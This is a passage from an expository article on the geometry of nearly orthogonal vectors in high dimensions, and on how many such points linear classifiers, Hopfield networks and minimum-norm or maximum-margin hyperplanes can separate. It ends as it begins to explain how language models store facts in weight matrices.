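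Constants in the exponent matter just as much. Musco's (2022) lecture course on algorithms for data science, *COMPSCI 514*, uses vectors whose coordinates are random signs divided by √d, so every vector has length exactly 1. The slides use a Chernoff bound of 2exp(−dε²/6) for each pair, which implies that ½exp(dε²/12) such vectors are pairwise nearly orthogonal with probability at least 3/4. For ε = 0.1 and d = 10,000, that is only about 2,080 vectors. The product of two independent random signs is itself a random sign, so Hoeffding's inequality, which Vershynin proves by the exponential moment method, gives 2exp(−dε²/2) for these vectors too. This exponent brings the count back to the tens of billions.

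Such a set has hardly any close neighbours. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, so if every absolute cosine is at most 0.01, all squared distances lie between 1.98 and 2.02. Musco points out that these distances provide little useful information for methods based on distance, such as finding the nearest neighbour. For most labelings of a set this much larger than d, no separating hyperplane exists either.

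### Limits on the number of vectors

The counts so far come from random vectors, and a careful design could do better. Two arguments limit by how much, whatever the design.

Lloyd Welch published one of them in 1974. Take n vectors of length 1 in dimension d. For each pair of coordinates a and b, let M_ab be the sum over all n vectors of the a-th coordinate times the b-th. Multiplying out shows that the squares of all d² numbers M_ab add up to the sum of ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩² over all i and j, including i = j. The d diagonal numbers M_aa add up to the sum of the squared lengths, which is n. Since d numbers with sum n have squares that add up to at least n²/d,

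n + n(n − 1)γ² ≥ n²/d, and therefore γ² ≥ (n − d)/(d(n − 1))

This is the Welch bound. For n = d it allows γ = 0, which an orthonormal basis achieves. For n = 2d, γ must be at least about 0.7/√d, and as n grows the bound approaches 1/√d. The absolute cosines can therefore all be well below 1/√d only if n is not much larger than d. In dimension 10,000, at most 13,333 vectors can have all their absolute cosines below 0.005.

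The Welch bound never exceeds 1/√d, however large n is, so it can't rule out enormous sets with γ = 0.1, but Noga Alon's rank argument can. It replaces each vector x with the list of all products of k of its coordinates, repeats included. The inner product of two such lists is ⟨x, z⟩ᵏ, so the new vectors still have length 1 but their cosines are at most γᵏ, which is far smaller than γ. After merging equal products, the lists occupy a larger number of dimensions, D, which is the number of ways to choose k coordinates out of d with repetition. If k is large enough that γᵏ ≤ 1/√n, the Welch bound applied to the new vectors gives n < 2D.

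Choosing k well leads to a limit of the form

n ≤ exp(C ε² d ln(1/ε))

for some constant C and any ε between 1/√d and ½. Apart from the constant and the factor ln(1/ε), the exponent is the same as for random vectors. The constants are far apart, however. For ε = 0.1 and d = 10,000, taking k = 280 in this argument shows that there are fewer than 10⁵⁶⁰ vectors, while the random construction gives about 10¹¹.

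Musco's slides state the limit without the logarithm, as 2^(Cε²d) for a constant C. This can't hold for every ε. At ε = 1/√d, it would allow at most 2^C vectors in any dimension, but the d coordinate axes are mutually perpendicular, and d exceeds 2^C in high dimensions.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

The same argument shows that we can compress any n points into few dimensions while roughly preserving all their distances. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees a linear map into m dimensions that changes every squared distance between two of the points by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Here m is of order ln n/ε² and doesn't depend on the original dimension.

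The map can be a matrix with m rows of independent normal entries, all divided by √m. For any fixed vector u of length 1, multiplying by this matrix gives a standard Gaussian vector divided by √m, whose squared length is close to 1. The exponential moment method shows that it exceeds 1 + ε with probability at most

exp(−m(ε − ln(1 + ε))/2)

and that it falls below 1 − ε at most as often. Applying this to the difference between each pair of points, scaled to length 1, and adding up the failure probabilities proves the lemma. For 50,000 points, ε = 0.1 and 99 percent probability, about 11,200 dimensions are enough, whether the points started in 20,000 dimensions or 20 million.

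We get nearly orthogonal Gaussian vectors when we apply this map to perpendicular points. The matrix sends the unit vector along the i-th axis of n-dimensional space to the matrix's i-th column, which is, up to scale, a Gaussian vector in m dimensions. So n perpendicular vectors become n independent Gaussian vectors, which are nearly perpendicular once m is large compared with ln n/ε².

This connection also limits how small m can be. A map that approximately preserves the lengths of the perpendicular vectors and the distances between them produces nearly perpendicular vectors, so by Alon's argument m must be at least of order ln n/(ε² ln(1/ε)). In 2017, Kasper Green Larsen and Jelani Nelson removed the ln(1/ε) factor for nearly the whole range of ε by counting how many different sets of points a map into m dimensions could distinguish.

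## What linear separability asks, and how many points satisfy it

A space of 10,000 dimensions has room for about 70 billion vectors whose pairwise cosines all lie between −0.1 and 0.1. It is tempting to conclude that hyperplanes can separate all of them. Whether that is true depends on the labels, because people use "linearly separable" for three different properties of a set of points:

| Property | Number of Gaussian points in dimension d | d = 100 |
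|---|---|---|
| Each single point has a hyperplane that cuts it off from all the others | at least about 2^(d/4) | 14 million |
| Every possible labeling has a separating hyperplane | d | 100 |
| A typical random labeling has a separating hyperplane | about 2d | about 200 |

### Cutting off a single point

To cut off the point xᵢ, the obvious weight vector to try is xᵢ itself. With a suitable offset it works if

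⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ < ‖xᵢ‖² for every other point xⱼ

Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, call a set Fisher separable if this holds for every point in it. The name comes from Fisher's linear discriminant, a classifier that reduces to this rule when the data have mean zero and the same spread in every direction.

Near-orthogonality implies that many Gaussian points satisfy the rule. Suppose the cosine between every two points is below ½ and no point is more than twice as long as another. Then ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ is less than ½ · ‖xᵢ‖ · 2‖xᵢ‖ = ‖xᵢ‖². By the union bound with ε = ½, some cosine reaches ½ with probability at most n²exp(−d/8), so all cosines are below ½ with probability at least 1 − δ for n up to √δ · exp(d/16). By the exponential moment method, the lengths of that many points all lie between ⅔√d and (4/3)√d with probability tending to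 1, so no point is more than twice as long as another.

With δ = 1 percent, this argument covers about 10²⁶ points in dimension 1,000 but only about 50 in dimension 100. It wastes a lot, because the rule doesn't need cosines as small as ½. A direct calculation does better. For a fixed xᵢ, the number ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩/‖xᵢ‖ is standard normal, and the rule fails when it is at least ‖xᵢ‖. This has probability at most ½exp(−‖xᵢ‖²/2). Averaging over xᵢ takes one factor of 2^(−1/2) for each coordinate and gives ½ · 2^(−d/2). There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the expected number of failures stays below δ for n up to

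√(2δ) · 2^(d/4)

Since 2^(d/4) is exp(0.173d), the coefficient in the exponent is almost three times the earlier 1/16. Grechuk and colleagues prove that no larger coefficient is possible for this rule. Their exact version guarantees that 14 million Gaussian points in dimension 100 are Fisher separable with 99 percent probability. In dimension 50 it guarantees this for 2,075 points, and in dimension 10 it doesn't guarantee it even for two.

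If distinct points all have the same length R, then ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ < R² for any two of them, whatever their angle, so a hyperplane can separate each point from the rest. Near-orthogonality isn't really what makes this possible. In the plane, a line can cut off any one of a million points on a circle. Gaussian points need a high dimension only because their lengths vary, so that a short point can lie among longer ones. In high dimension the lengths hardly vary, and the points behave as if they were on a sphere.

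Theorems of this type are called stochastic separation theorems. Gorban and Tyukin proved in 2017 that exponentially many uniform random points in a ball are Fisher separable. Their proof uses the fact that, for a given point y in the unit ball, the points x that violate the rule, with ⟨x, y⟩ ≥ ‖x‖², fill a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the origin to y. Its radius is at most ½, so it takes up at most a fraction 2^(−d) of the unit ball's volume. Summing this bound over all pairs allows n to be of order 2^(d/2), or about 10¹⁴ points in dimension 100.

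The same geometry works for distributions that are far from uniform, as long as no small region carries much of the probability. Grechuk and colleagues give an example in dimension 100. They fix 828,000 arbitrary points in the unit ball and draw one more point x from a density that is at most 3 × 10¹² times the uniform density. With 99 percent probability, x satisfies the stricter rule ⟨x, y⟩ < 0.8‖x‖² for each of these points y.

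Fewer points stay Fisher separable when the distribution has heavy tails, because a single huge coordinate can make one point's inner product with another exceed the other's squared length. For example, if the coordinates are independent with a density proportional to exp(−√2|x|), the number of points that stay separable grows only about as fast as exp(b√d) for some constant b.

The rule can also miss separable points, since another weight vector may cut off xᵢ when xᵢ as the weight vector does not. Some hyperplane cuts off xᵢ exactly when xᵢ lies outside the convex hull of the other points, the smallest convex region that contains them. Sidorov and Zolotykh (2020), in *Linear and Fisher Separability of Random Points in the d-dimensional Spherical Layer*, compared the rule with arbitrary hyperplanes in simulations with 1,000 and 10,000 random points between two concentric spheres. Arbitrary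 hyperplanes could cut off every point at noticeably lower dimensions than the rule could.

*Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (2018) applies these results to repairing a trained system. If the system makes a mistake in one situation, a linear classifier can detect that situation and override the output, without changing the outputs in other situations.

But this result only covers labelings that cut off a single point, and it implies nothing about the others. Of the 2^(14 million) ways to label 14 million points, only 14 million have a single +1 and another 14 million have a single −1.

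### Every labeling

For n ≤ d, all 2ⁿ labelings of n Gaussian points have a separating hyperplane through the origin. The points are linearly independent with probability 1, because a dependence would require some point to fall in the subspace spanned by the earlier ones, which has zero volume. Their Gram matrix is therefore invertible, which is enough to fit any labels.

Any d + 1 points in dimension d have a labeling that no hyperplane through the origin can separate. The points satisfy some equation c₁x₁ + … + c_{d+1}x_{d+1} = 0 with the cᵢ not all zero. Label each point with the sign of its cᵢ, or with either sign if cᵢ = 0. A weight vector w that fits these labels would make every nonzero cᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ positive, so their sum would be positive, but the sum equals ⟨w, 0⟩ = 0. For example, the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) satisfy x₁ + x₂ − x₃ = 0, and no line through the origin can have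 the first two on its positive side and the third on its negative side.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that every labeling is separable by a hyperplane. It is d for hyperplanes through the origin and d + 1 if they may have an offset.

This limit can be too pessimistic. If d + 1 points are in general position, all the numbers cᵢ are nonzero and the equation is unique up to scale, so only the labeling above and its opposite fail. In dimension 100, that is 2 of the 2¹⁰¹ labelings of 101 points. An adversary would choose one of these two, but labels assigned by coin flips would almost never match either.

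### A random labeling: Cover's theorem

The number of labelings that have a separating hyperplane has an exact formula. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, showed that for points in general position this number depends only on n and d. Ludwig Schläfli found the underlying count of regions in the nineteenth century, and several people had rediscovered it by the early 1960s.

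Let C(n, d) be the number of labelings of n points that some hyperplane through the origin separates. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi, 2019) gives a compact version of the proof, which adds one point at a time. Suppose some hyperplane separates a labeling of the first n points. A new point z falls on one side of that hyperplane, so at least one label for z is possible.

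Both labels are possible for z exactly when some hyperplane that separates the old points also passes through z. If there is one, tilting it slightly puts z on either side and keeps the old points separated. If there isn't, z lies on the same side of every separating hyperplane, because a hyperplane that moves continuously while separating the old points can't get from one side of z to the other without passing through z.

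It remains to count the labelings for which a hyperplane can pass through z. Its weight vector must be perpendicular to z, so it lies in a space of dimension d − 1. Only the parts of the old points inside that space affect the outputs. These parts are again n points in general position, so there are C(n, d − 1) such labelings. Each of them gives two labelings of the larger set, and every other separable labeling gives one. Therefore

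C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1)

The starting values are C(1, d) = 2, since a single nonzero point can have either label, and C(n, 0) = 0. The solution is

C(n, d) = 2 × [the sum of the binomial coefficients (n − 1 choose k) for k from 0 to d − 1]

For four points in the plane, the formula gives C(4, 2) = 2 × (1 + 3) = 8, so half of the 16 labelings are separable. We can check this by rotating the weight vector through a full turn. The line crosses each point twice, and the labeling changes at each crossing, so there are eight labelings in all.

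Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the probability that a random labeling is separable. It has a simple interpretation:

C(n, d)/2ⁿ = the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin show fewer than d heads

For n ≤ d the probability of separation is 1, because n − 1 tosses can't give d heads. For n = 2d it is exactly ½, because in 2d − 1 tosses exactly one of heads and tails comes up fewer than d times, with equal probability for each. If points with random labels arrive one by one, the number that a hyperplane can separate before the first failure is the number of tosses needed to get d heads, which has mean 2d and standard deviation √(2d).

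So the change from "almost always separable" to "almost never separable" becomes sharp in high dimension, taking place within a few multiples of √(2d) points around 2d. In dimension 100, 2d is 200 and √(2d) is about 14. In dimension 10,000, they are 20,000 and about 141. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of notes from New York University, includes a normal approximation that makes the probability easy to compute for large n.

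| n/d | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 91% | above 99.99% | above 99.99% |
| 1.8 | 69% | 93% | above 99.99% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2.2 | 33% | 9% | 0.001% |
| 2.5 | 15% | 0.08% | below 0.001% |

Cover proposed 2d, or two random points per weight, as the natural capacity of a linear classifier. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, define this capacity for general feature maps as the largest n for which at least half the labelings of almost every set of n points are separable. For hyperplanes through the origin, it is twice the VC dimension because it requires only half the labelings to be separable instead of all of them. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, use a version for clouds of points to measure how well a network's layers separate categories.

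Points in general position have the same number of separable labelings whether they are nearly perpendicular or nearly parallel. The points don't have to be Gaussian either, since any distribution with a density produces points in general position with probability 1. Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, fitted linear classifiers to randomly labelled images of digits, clothes and everyday objects, passed through fixed feature maps. The lowest training loss, plotted against n/d, was indistinguishable from the curve for Gaussian points. Points that aren't in general position have fewer separable labelings, and data confined to a subspace behave as if d were the dimension of that subspace. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) treats such cases.

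Coin-flip labels also give the lowest probability of separation under the conditions of a theorem that Uli Wagner and Emo Welzl proved in 2001, which Kuchelmeister (2024) reviews in *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes*. If the labelled points are independent draws from one distribution, and the products yᵢxᵢ have a density, then the data are separable with at least the probability in Cover's formula. Equality holds only when the distribution of yᵢxᵢ is balanced around the origin, as it is for Gaussian points with random labels. Labels that depend on the points, as most real labels do, can raise the probability but not lower it.

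### Requiring a margin

Cover's count includes hyperplanes that pass very close to some of the points. In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated how many randomly labelled points a hyperplane can separate if every point must lie at least a distance κ from it. She considered the fraction of all weight vectors that do this, which physicists call the Gardner volume. Each new point reduces this fraction, and *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (2025) describes the capacity as the ratio n/d at which the fraction starts to collapse faster than exponentially in d.

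For standard Gaussian points in high dimension, the largest possible ratio is

n/d = 1 / (the integral of (t + κ)²φ(t) over t ≥ −κ)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) goes through the derivation. At κ = 0 the integral covers half of the mean of t², which is 1, so it equals ½ and the ratio is 2, in agreement with Cover.

The formula also has an interpretation that doesn't require the physics. For a weight vector of length 1 chosen independently of the labels, the label times the output at each point is a standard normal number t, which falls short of κ by κ − t whenever t < κ. By symmetry, the integral is the mean square of this shortfall. The formula therefore says that a hyperplane with margin κ exists as long as the total squared shortfall over all n points is less than d. For κ = 0, half the points start on the wrong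 side, and the total is n/2.

Gardner derived the formula with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that doesn't amount to a proof. Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi later proved the formula, and *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024) relies on their theorem. *Negative spherical perceptron* (2013) states the result for every κ ≥ 0 and refers to a second proof that its author presented elsewhere, using a different method.

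Solving for κ gives the largest margin at each ratio n/d. For comparison, perpendicular points of length √d, the typical length of Gaussian points, have a margin of √(d/n) for every labeling.

| n/d | Largest margin, Gaussian points with random labels | Margin, perpendicular points of length √d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.19 | no such points |
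| 2 | 0 | no such points |

When κ is 2 or more, the integral is almost exactly 1 + κ², so the margin is about √(d/n − 1). A Gaussian set with far fewer points than dimensions therefore has nearly the same margin as a perpendicular set. As n approaches 2d, the margin shrinks to zero, although each pair of points is still nearly perpendicular.

### Testing the claim that near-orthogonality makes points separable

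Points can be separable even when they are far from orthogonal. Suppose 100 points in dimension 101 all have first coordinate 10, and the i-th point also has a 1 in coordinate i + 1 and zeros elsewhere. All the points have length about 10.05, and every pair has cosine 100/101, an angle of about 8 degrees. For any labeling, the weight vector with first coordinate 0 and the 100 labels as its other coordinates has an inner product with each point exactly equal to that point's label, so every labeling is separable.

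The cost shows up in the margin. If half the labels are +1, the largest margin for a hyperplane through the origin is 0.1, ten times smaller than for perpendicular points of the same length. Replacing the 10 with 1,000 brings all the angles below a tenth of a degree. Every labeling is still separable, but the margin is still 0.1 while the points are now 1,000 long. The sum rule fails badly on these points: unless the labels add up to exactly zero, its output has the same sign everywhere. (Subtracting the shared first coordinate would make the points perpendicular and cure both problems, which is one reason to centre data.)

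Nearly orthogonal points can fail to be linearly separable. For example, among 30,000 Gaussian points in dimension 10,000, every absolute cosine is below about 0.071 with 99 percent probability, so every pair is within about four degrees of perpendicular. But n/d is 3, and the probability that a random labeling of the points is separable is less than 10^(−700).

The set of 70 billion vectors from the start of this section is a more extreme case. Cover's formula is an upper bound for any set of points, whether or not they are in general position. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) shows this for hyperplanes with an offset. For 70 billion points in dimension 10,000, the number of separable labelings has fewer than 73,000 digits, while the total number of labelings has more than 21 billion. A hyperplane can separate any one of these vectors from the rest, since they all have length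 1, but almost none of the labelings are separable.

The claim is true if the cosines are small compared with 1/n. For points of equal length with γ < 1/(n − 1), the other points' terms in the sum rule can't outweigh a point's own term, so every labeling is separable. In dimension 10,000, this condition holds for only about 27 Gaussian points, but every labeling of 10,000 such points is separable because they are linearly independent.

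General position and the ratio n/d therefore decide whether a separating hyperplane exists, at least for random labels. Near-orthogonality affects how wide the margin is and how much work it takes to find a hyperplane. Linear programming finds one whenever it exists, but simpler methods depend on the margin. The perceptron algorithm is an example. Let R be the length of the longest point, and let v be the weight vector of length 1 with the largest margin κ. Each update adds yx for a misclassified point, which raises ⟨w, v⟩ by at least κ and ‖w‖² by at most R². After T updates, Tκ ≤ ⟨w, v⟩ ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ R√T, so

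T ≤ (R/κ)²

For 1,000 perpendicular points of equal length, the bound is 1,000 updates. For 1,000 Gaussian points in dimension 10,000 with random labels, the points have length about 100 and the margin is about 3, so the bound is about 1,100. For 1,000 nearly parallel points like those above, with first coordinate 10 and half the labels +1, the bound is 101,000.

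## Classifiers that nearly orthogonal inputs make possible

The perceptron algorithm may revisit a point many times before it stops, while the sum rule needs only one pass. The sum rule always works on perpendicular points, but it works on Gaussian points only up to a certain number, which depends heavily on how the labels are chosen.

### The sum rule as signal plus noise

Multiply the sum rule's output at xⱼ by the label yⱼ, so that a positive score means a correct answer:

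score of xⱼ = ‖xⱼ‖² + (the sum of yᵢyⱼ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ over all the other points i)

The squared length, about d, is the signal, and the sum over the other points is noise. Suppose first that the labels are chosen without looking at the points, for example by coin flips. If we hold xⱼ fixed, the n − 1 noise terms are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance ‖xⱼ‖². Their sum is therefore exactly normal with standard deviation ‖xⱼ‖√(n − 1), or about √(nd). With 100 points in dimension 10,000, the signal is about 10,000 and the noise is typically around 1,000.

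The rule gets xⱼ wrong when the noise is negative and larger in magnitude than the signal, which happens with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds √(d/n). The share of wrong points is about 0.08 percent for n = d/10, 2.3 percent for n = d/4, 16 percent for n = d and 24 percent for n = 2d. Accuracy falls gradually as n grows, and is still about 54 percent at n = 100d.

Getting every point right is a stricter demand. For a fixed xⱼ, the chance of an error is at most ½exp(−‖xⱼ‖²/(2(n − 1))). Averaging over xⱼ takes one factor of (1 − 1/n)^(1/2) for each coordinate, and the union bound over n points then gives

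P(some point is wrong) ≤ (n/2) · exp(−d/(2n))

This tends to 0 if n stays below d/(2 ln n) by a constant factor. In dimension 10,000, solving n = d/(2 ln n) gives about 750 points. If we use the exact normal tail instead of its exponential bound, the probability that the rule classifies all its points correctly is 95 percent for n = 700 and about 50 percent for n = 980.

### Labels from an adversary

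An adversary who has seen the points can make the noise terms add up instead of cancelling. It is enough to pick one target point xⱼ and give every other point the label that makes its term negative. A normal variable with standard deviation √d has a mean absolute value of √(2d/π), or about 0.8√d. The noise at xⱼ is then about −(n − 1)√(2d/π), and it outweighs the signal d once n reaches about

√(πd/2)

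In dimension 10,000 this is 125 points. The adversary can also target the most vulnerable point, which lowers the number a little. With 95 percent probability, the sum rule classifies every point correctly under every labeling of up to about 100 points.

Labelings that break the sum rule are extremely rare. For 125 points in dimension 10,000, labels chosen by coin flips would do so about twice in 10¹⁷ attempts. The difference between 125 and 750 points arises because the noise grows in proportion to √n for random labels and to n for adversarial ones.

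### The same calculation in Hopfield networks

This calculation gave the capacity of a classical model of memory long before anyone applied it to neural network memorization. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network of d neurons, each in state +1 or −1, that stores n patterns of d signs each. At every step a neuron takes the sign of a weighted sum of the other neurons' states. The weight between two neurons is the sum, over all patterns, of the product of their states in each pattern, a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb.

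Each neuron is then a sum-rule classifier. It classifies the patterns with that neuron's own entry removed, and the removed entries are the labels. If the patterns are random, the signal is about d and the noise about √(nd), as before. Stojnic (2024), in *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory*, recounts that Hopfield used this argument to predict a capacity of about 0.14d patterns with 0.4 percent of the entries wrong. This matches the sum rule's error rate at n = 0.14d.

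The literature gives two formulas for error-free recall, and the union bound explains both. Recalling one given pattern without errors requires all d neurons to be right, which works up to about d/(2 ln d) stored patterns, the figure in Stojnic's survey. Recalling all n patterns requires nd correct answers, and since n is close to d on a logarithmic scale, ln(nd) is about 2 ln d. The limit is then d/(4 ln d), the figure in *Efficient and optimal binary Hopfield associative memory storage using minimum probability flow* (2012). In dimension 10,000, the two limits are about 540 and 270 patterns.

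Unlike a classifier, a Hopfield network feeds its outputs back in as inputs, so a few wrong entries add noise to the next step and can cause more wrong entries. In 1985, Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used the replica method to find the ratio of n to d above which recall breaks down. According to Tyulmankov (2024), in *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*, that ratio is 0.138, and below it fewer than 1.5 percent of the recalled entries are wrong. A sum-rule classifier makes only slightly more mistakes above the same ratio. Stojnic reports that the best rigorous lower bound for the same kind of recall was 0.113d.

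The argument needs the patterns to be nearly orthogonal. If most entries are +1, every pair of patterns shares a common component and the cross terms stop cancelling. Tyulmankov notes that Hebb's rule then stores at most a constant number of patterns, however many neurons there are. Correlation can be harmless in a different task. *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (Stojnic, 2026) analyses networks that store several noisy copies of each pattern but not the pattern itself. These networks can still recover a number of originals proportional to d, with a ratio that depends on the number of copies and their noise level.

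### Small entries and a well-conditioned Gram matrix

The sum rule works for every labeling exactly when the Gram matrix G is diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The earlier condition for points of equal length, (n − 1)γ < 1, guarantees diagonal dominance. It covers only about 27 Gaussian points in dimension 10,000, well short of the 100 above, because it treats every off-diagonal entry as if it were as large as the largest one.

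Diagonal dominance also makes G invertible. Suppose Gz = 0 for some nonzero vector z, and let zⱼ be its largest entry in absolute value. In row j, the off-diagonal terms must sum to −zⱼ‖xⱼ‖². But diagonal dominance makes their sum smaller than |zⱼ| ‖xⱼ‖² in absolute value, so no such z exists.

We can't improve on this condition knowing only γ. The vectors from the center of a regular simplex (such as a triangle in the plane or a tetrahedron in space) to its d + 1 corners have pairwise cosines of −1/d, so (n − 1)γ = 1. These vectors add up to zero, so G is singular (not invertible), and if all the labels are +1, the sum rule's weight vector is zero. In dimension 10,000 there are 10,001 such vectors, each within 0.006 degrees of perpendicular to every other.

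This worst case is far too pessimistic for random points, because the off-diagonal entries of G have random signs and mostly cancel. The eigenvalues of G, the numbers λ for which Gz = λz has a nonzero solution z, take this cancellation into account. The smallest eigenvalue is the smallest squared length of z₁x₁ + … + zₙxₙ when the squares of the zᵢ add up to 1. If it is well above zero, no such combination of the points comes close to cancelling out.

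For Gaussian points with n below d, random matrix theory puts nearly all the eigenvalues of G/d between

(1 − √(n/d))² and (1 + √(n/d))²

when n and d are large. Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur found the limiting distribution, which has these edges, in 1967. We can see roughly where the edges come from. For a single fixed z, the combination z₁x₁ + … + zₙxₙ is itself a standard Gaussian vector, with length √d give or take 0.7. Searching over all z in n dimensions for the longest or shortest combination moves this length by about √n in either direction. Squaring √d ± √n and dividing by d gives the two edges.

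For 1,000 points in dimension 10,000, the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries in a typical row of G add up to about eight times the diagonal entry, so G is far from diagonally dominant. The eigenvalues of G/d still lie between about 0.47 and 1.73. Because the largest is less than four times the smallest, G is well-conditioned, which means that solving linear equations with it doesn't magnify errors much.

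When n is larger than d, at least n − d eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are exactly zero, because the points span at most d dimensions. This is true however small the off-diagonal entries are. The 30,000 points in dimension 10,000 from the previous section have pairwise cosines below about 0.071, yet two thirds of the eigenvalues of their Gram matrix are zero. Nonlinear features can get around this limit by mapping the points into a higher-dimensional space.

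### The minimum-norm classifier

When G is invertible, solving Gα = y gives the minimum-norm classifier, the shortest weight vector that outputs every label exactly. The sum rule amounts to treating G as d times the identity matrix, which gives α = y/d. The minimum-norm classifier uses G itself and so removes the noise entirely.

Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If it starts from w = 0 and minimizes the squared error on the labels, its first step points along the sum rule's weight vector, and further steps converge to the minimum-norm classifier. The number of steps needed depends on the eigenvalues of the inputs' Gram matrix. With the best fixed step size, reducing the error in the outputs a hundredfold takes at most about 9 steps for n = d/10, but can take about 3,300 steps for n = 0.9d.

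Every output is +1 or −1, so all the points lie at the same distance, 1/‖w‖, from the hyperplane. We can find this distance when the points are Gaussian and the labels don't depend on them. Mixing the n points with one another by a rotation doesn't change their joint distribution, so the distribution of ‖w‖ depends on the labels only through the sum of their squares, which is n. We can therefore replace the labels with (√n, 0, …, 0). The classifier then has to output √n at x₁ and 0 at the other points.

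The shortest weight vector that does this points along the part of x₁ that is perpendicular to the other n − 1 points. That part is a standard Gaussian vector in the remaining d − n + 1 dimensions, with length about √(d − n + 1). The weight vector has length √n divided by this number, so for large d − n the margin is about

√((d − n)/n)

When n is far below d, no hyperplane through the origin can have a much larger margin than the sum rule's. For a weight vector v of length 1, the average of yⱼ⟨v, xⱼ⟩ over all points is the inner product of v with the sum rule's weight vector, divided by n. That inner product is at most the length of the sum rule's weight vector, which is about √(nd), so the average is at most about √(d/n). The margin is the smallest of the values yⱼ⟨v, xⱼ⟩, so it is also at most about √(d/n).

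The sum rule's average distance reaches this ceiling, but the distances have a standard deviation of about 1. The nearest point is about √(2 ln n) closer to the hyperplane than the average. The minimum-norm classifier makes all the distances equal, which slightly lowers their average. The table below gives the margins for dimension 10,000 and random labels, with the fourth column computed from Gardner's formula.

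| Number of points n | Sum rule (median) | Minimum-norm classifier | Largest possible margin | Ceiling √(d/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 | 9.95 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 500 | 1.5 | 4.36 | 4.36 | 4.47 |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.16 |
| 5,000 | some points wrong | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.41 |
| 9,000 | some points wrong | 0.33 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | some points wrong | about 0.01 | 0.47 | 1 |

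When n is close to d, the minimum-norm classifier needs a very long w to fit every label exactly. This is because an exact fit puts every point at the same distance from the hyperplane, and w could be shorter if some points were allowed to lie further away than the rest.

### When the minimum-norm classifier has the largest margin

In the first rows of the table, the minimum-norm and maximum-margin classifiers are usually the same hyperplane. The support vectors are the points that lie exactly at the margin of the maximum-margin classifier, and removing the other points would not change the hyperplane. If every point is a support vector, all the points are equally far from the hyperplane and the two classifiers coincide.

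Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (*Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, 2020) proved that for Gaussian points and any labels fixed in advance, every training point is a support vector with probability at least 1 − 2/n once d > 10n ln n + n − 1. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (*Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, 2021) then found the exact location of the transition, d = 2n ln n. They also ran 400 trials at each combination of n and d for six coordinate distributions, some of them discrete or heavy-tailed, and saw the transition at the same place in all six.

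This is the same threshold as the sum rule's. If the minimum-norm classifier fitted to every point except xⱼ already gives xⱼ the right sign, with an output of size at least 1, then adding xⱼ doesn't change the classifier, so xⱼ is not a support vector. When n is far below d, this classifier is close to the sum rule divided by d, so xⱼ is not a support vector when the noise at xⱼ exceeds d. The sum rule fails at xⱼ when the noise is below −d. The noise is symmetric around zero, so the two events are equally likely.

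As with the sum rule, it matters whether the labels can depend on the points. Muthukumar and colleagues require d to be more than about 5,000n² ln n for every point to be a support vector under all 2ⁿ labelings at once. The sum rule needs d of about 2n²/π to work when an adversary chooses the labels, so both conditions grow roughly as n².

### The thresholds side by side

The table below lists the limits for Gaussian points in dimension 10,000. The last column gives the largest number of points for which the method works with 95 percent probability.

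| Method | Labels | Rough limit on n | d = 10,000 | With 95 percent probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule, using only the largest cosine γ | any | (n − 1)γ < 1 | 27 | 27 |
| Sum rule | adversarial | √(πd/2) | 125 | 100 |
| Sum rule | random | d/(2 ln n) | 750 | 700 |
| Minimum-norm classifier | any | d | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Any hyperplane through the origin | random | 2d | 20,000 | 19,770 |

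The first three rows rely mainly on near-orthogonality, because the classifier is a plain sum and the cross terms must stay small. The fourth row needs only linear independence, and the fifth only general position. The capacity of a Hopfield network increases in a similar way. Tyulmankov gives capacities of 0.138d for Hebb's rule with a few errors, d for the pseudo-inverse rule, and 2d for the best possible weights. The pseudo-inverse rule corrects for the overlaps between patterns much as the minimum-norm classifier does.

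### Storing pairs of vectors in a matrix

A weight vector assigns each point a label of +1 or −1, but a weight matrix can assign each point a whole vector. Several recent theories explain how language models recall facts in this way. Language models represent each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector called an embedding. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, processes these vectors largely by multiplying them by matrices of learned weights.

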